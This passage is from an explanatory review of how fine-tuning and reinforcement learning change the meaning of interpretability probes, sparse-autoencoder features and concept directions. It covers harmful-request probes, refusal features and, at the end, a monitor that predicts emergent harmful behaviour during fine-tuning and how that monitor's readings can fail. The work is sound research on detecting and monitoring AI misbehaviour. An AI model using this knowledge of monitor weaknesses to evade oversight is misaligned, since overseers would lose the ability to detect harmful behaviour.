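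Reuse of a direction for a new meaning is harder to notice. Suppose the activations for medical and ordinary texts stay where they were, but those for weapons requests move from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and this direction now triggers refusals in later layers. A new probe trained on medical and ordinary texts finds the same direction as before. Someone would notice the change only by testing the detector on weapons requests or intervening on the activations. For example, adding (2, 0) to the activations for an ordinary request, which used to make medical words more likely, now makes the model refuse.

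The reconstruction error of an old sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help reveal whether meanings have changed, but a low error doesn't show that the old labels still fit. If the SAE's only feature is "medical", along (1, 0), it reconstructs the rotated activation (1.73, 1) as (1.73, 0), with a squared error of 1. If it also has a feature along (0, 1), the reconstruction is perfect, but part of it comes from a feature whose label has nothing to do with medicine.

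| Measurement | Shift | Rotation | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between old and new directions | Stays at 1 | Falls | Can stay at 1 |
| Fresh probe | Same direction, new threshold | New direction | Can look the same as the old one |
| Error of an old SAE | Can rise | Can rise | Can stay the same |
| Intervention along the old direction | Usually the same effect | Usually a weaker effect | A different effect |

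Real updates can combine all three.

### A rotated direction that still works

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The prompts used to train the probes had similar alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

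The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the probability of ranking a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation were the only problem and both groups were evenly spread, the probes should have kept 82–86% of the separation between the groups in the reasoning models. They kept 88–98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. Directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt started with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

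The probes' thresholds transferred less well. The probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous in the base models and 38–68% in the reasoning models. The AUC for separating these prompts from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042, so the likely cause is a shift in the scores.

### Gemma through its old features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model that already followed instructions. Three copies each learned a different task from 2,000 examples: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving maths problems, and refusing harmful requests. The fourth learned to call software tools from only 50 examples. Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same test texts and passed their activations through SAEs trained on the original. The table shows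 the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models, for both their activations and their SAE feature values.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

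Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning. The feature values clearly changed, but their similarity is hard to compare with that of the activations. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), and the 10 is the same for every text. The cosine similarity between the two activations is 0.99. An SAE that subtracts the constant 10 and has one feature for each of the other numbers gives (1, 0) and then (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Tsatsos similarly warns that a few very large numbers can dominate the cosine similarity of raw activations.

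Feature values can also exaggerate a change. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1, a drop in its pre-activation from 1.01 to 0.99 changes its value from 1.01 to zero. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would help show how much of the difference is meaningful. The study reports no reconstruction errors or interventions on the model's behaviour, so its results can't distinguish rotation from reuse.

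Chopra also concludes that refusal training mainly affects early layers, because 30 features switched on or off in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But the method selects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts probably reflect three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. In the table, refusal training changed the feature values more in layer 22 than in layer 7.

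### Old features in new contexts

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of reuse. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The reconstructions were 7–8% worse, mostly because the text changed from web pages to chats. The change of model accounted for only 2–3%.

They then looked at tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Even there, the old SAE's squared error was only 0.3–0.7 times the squared difference between the two activations, so it captured much of what was new in the chat model. But it used largely different features for the two models, since only 10–50% of the features active in at least one were active in both. Because these tokens had the largest differences, the overlap elsewhere is probably higher.

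In a case study on refusal in Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 features that best distinguished harmful requests in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model. In interventions, a direction built from the chat model's features affected refusals much more strongly than one built from the base model's features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning activates existing concepts in new contexts. A label based only on the base model's texts could miss these contexts, even if it was accurate when written.

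Older evidence also suggests that fine-tuning reuses much of what a network has learned. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" to existing capabilities. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave safe advice again when given activations from its earlier version. Its later layers could evidently still use the old activations, though this doesn't show that every direction kept its meaning.

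### When the old dictionary stops fitting

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change in CLIP's image encoder after ten passes through ImageNet. They compared the original and fine-tuned versions by centred kernel alignment (CKA), using an SAE trained on the original. To calculate CKA, one subtracts each model's average activation, takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of images within each model, and finds the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists.

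| Version | CKA with original | Variance the old SAE can't explain | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on any change in activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Penalty based on SAE features | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After standard fine-tuning, the old SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation, which would score 1. A uniform shift in the activations could cause this by itself, but shifts and rotations that apply equally to all images don't affect CKA. The CKA of 0.40 therefore shows that the relationships between images also changed, which supports the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning altered the basis of the representation.

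The concepts may have survived better than the SAE's features. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the text vector for each possible label. Morelli and colleagues cite earlier results in which standard fine-tuning left the text vectors unchanged but lowered this method's average accuracy on four other image collections from 86.7% to 83.1%. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* calls this kind of loss "concept forgetting".

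The SAE-based penalty limits which features can change. Let Δ*r* be the change in an image's activation since the original model, Δ*s* the change in its feature values and *W* the matrix of feature directions. Training adds

λ₁‖Δ*r* − *W*Δ*s*‖² + λ₂ × (total value of newly active features / number of features in the dictionary)

to the usual loss. The first term discourages changes that the dictionary can't express. The second discourages features that were inactive for the same image in the original model. Features that were already active can become stronger or weaker. For example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, and its "schooner" feature was the strongest. After training with the penalty, "pirate ship" was the strongest and "schooner" was still active.

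A simpler penalty on ‖Δ*r*‖² preserved the geometry as well as the SAE penalty did, with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (82.8% against 82.9%). The SAE penalty kept more of the same features active, but this is close to what it directly optimizes. Feature overlap also doesn't measure whether those features kept their meanings.

Neither penalty reduced accuracy on the new task here below the 81.3% reached by standard fine-tuning. However, Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that holding old representations in place made networks worse at learning later tasks. *From Weights to Features* (2026) applies a feature-based penalty to language models.

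### Small movements after reinforcement learning

*Capsule Lens* tracks a concept by scaling each of its activations to length one and averaging them. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, for 200 steps of reinforcement learning and measured how far the average directions for 1,000 visual concepts moved. In the last layer, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.026, an angle of 13 degrees. Earlier layers barely changed. Even without further training, two directions calculated from separate sets of 50 pictures of the same concept differed by 0.014 on average across several models.

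In a second experiment, 750 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems moved the average directions in a language model by less than 0.000007, while its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. When CLIP was trained from scratch, directions in its final layer typically moved far more, by 0.65 to 0.87 (roughly 70 to 83 degrees) between the tenth pass through the data and the end of training.

The small changes are only weak evidence that labels would survive, because an average direction includes everything the pictures share. Suppose the average activation for pictures of dogs goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), where all pictures share the 10. The cosine distance is only 0.02, although the part specific to dogs has reversed. In Qwen2-VL, the regions fitted around the average directions distinguished visual concepts barely better than chance (a score of 0.507, where chance is 0.5). The concepts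 shown for the last layer all moved by similar amounts, between 0.018 and 0.033, so much of the movement may have been shared.

### Why the results differ

The kind of training probably matters. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, models trained only with reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with cosines of at least 0.9998. The cosines were between 0.79 and 0.96 for the reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples. The reinforcement learning runs were fairly small, though, so they don't show that reinforcement learning always preserves meanings.

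The length of training may matter too. Ten passes through ImageNet took roughly 400,000 steps, compared with 200 for Qwen2-VL. But 750 steps on maths moved concept directions less than Qwen2-VL's 200 steps did, so length can't be the only factor.

Feature values in Gemma and concept directions in Qwen2-VL changed most in the deepest layers tested. One possible reason, given in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), is that each layer passes on changes from earlier layers and can add its own.

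The studies also used different methods to locate concepts. An average direction can hide a change that a list of sparse features would show, and a feature's threshold can make a small change look large. None of these studies used all the measures on the same network, so we can't conclude from their numbers that Gemma's concepts changed more than Qwen2-VL's.

### What to recheck after an update

Someone who uses a labelled direction to detect a concept should run new labelled examples through the updated model and check separately whether examples of the concept still score higher than the others and whether the old threshold still separates them. If the ranking is still good but there are more errors, a new threshold may be enough. If the ranking is worse, training a new probe can show whether the concept is still readable along another direction. The examples should include the topics the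 update was meant to change, because the network may have reused the original direction for them.

To check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature keeps its meaning after further training, users can compare the SAE's reconstruction error on the same texts before and after the update, then read the texts that now activate the feature and score how well its name fits them. Training a new SAE and comparing its features with the old ones is less informative, because SAEs trained on the same unchanged model with different random seeds already differ in many features.

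If the label is used for steering or to support a claim about a pathway, the user has to repeat the interventions after further training, because later layers may respond differently to the direction even if it has not changed.

Directions found before fine-tuning can still help predict a model's behaviour afterwards, even if their labels are no longer quite accurate. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured seven directions in each of four language models before fine-tuning, with labels such as "honesty" and "power-seeking". They used movements along these directions to predict when narrow training would cause harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. On training data that was new to the monitor, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The method needs a stable link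 between the readings and the behaviour, but it would still work if the "honesty" direction no longer represented honesty. Harmless training sometimes caused large movements too, and the researchers warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different training method or model.
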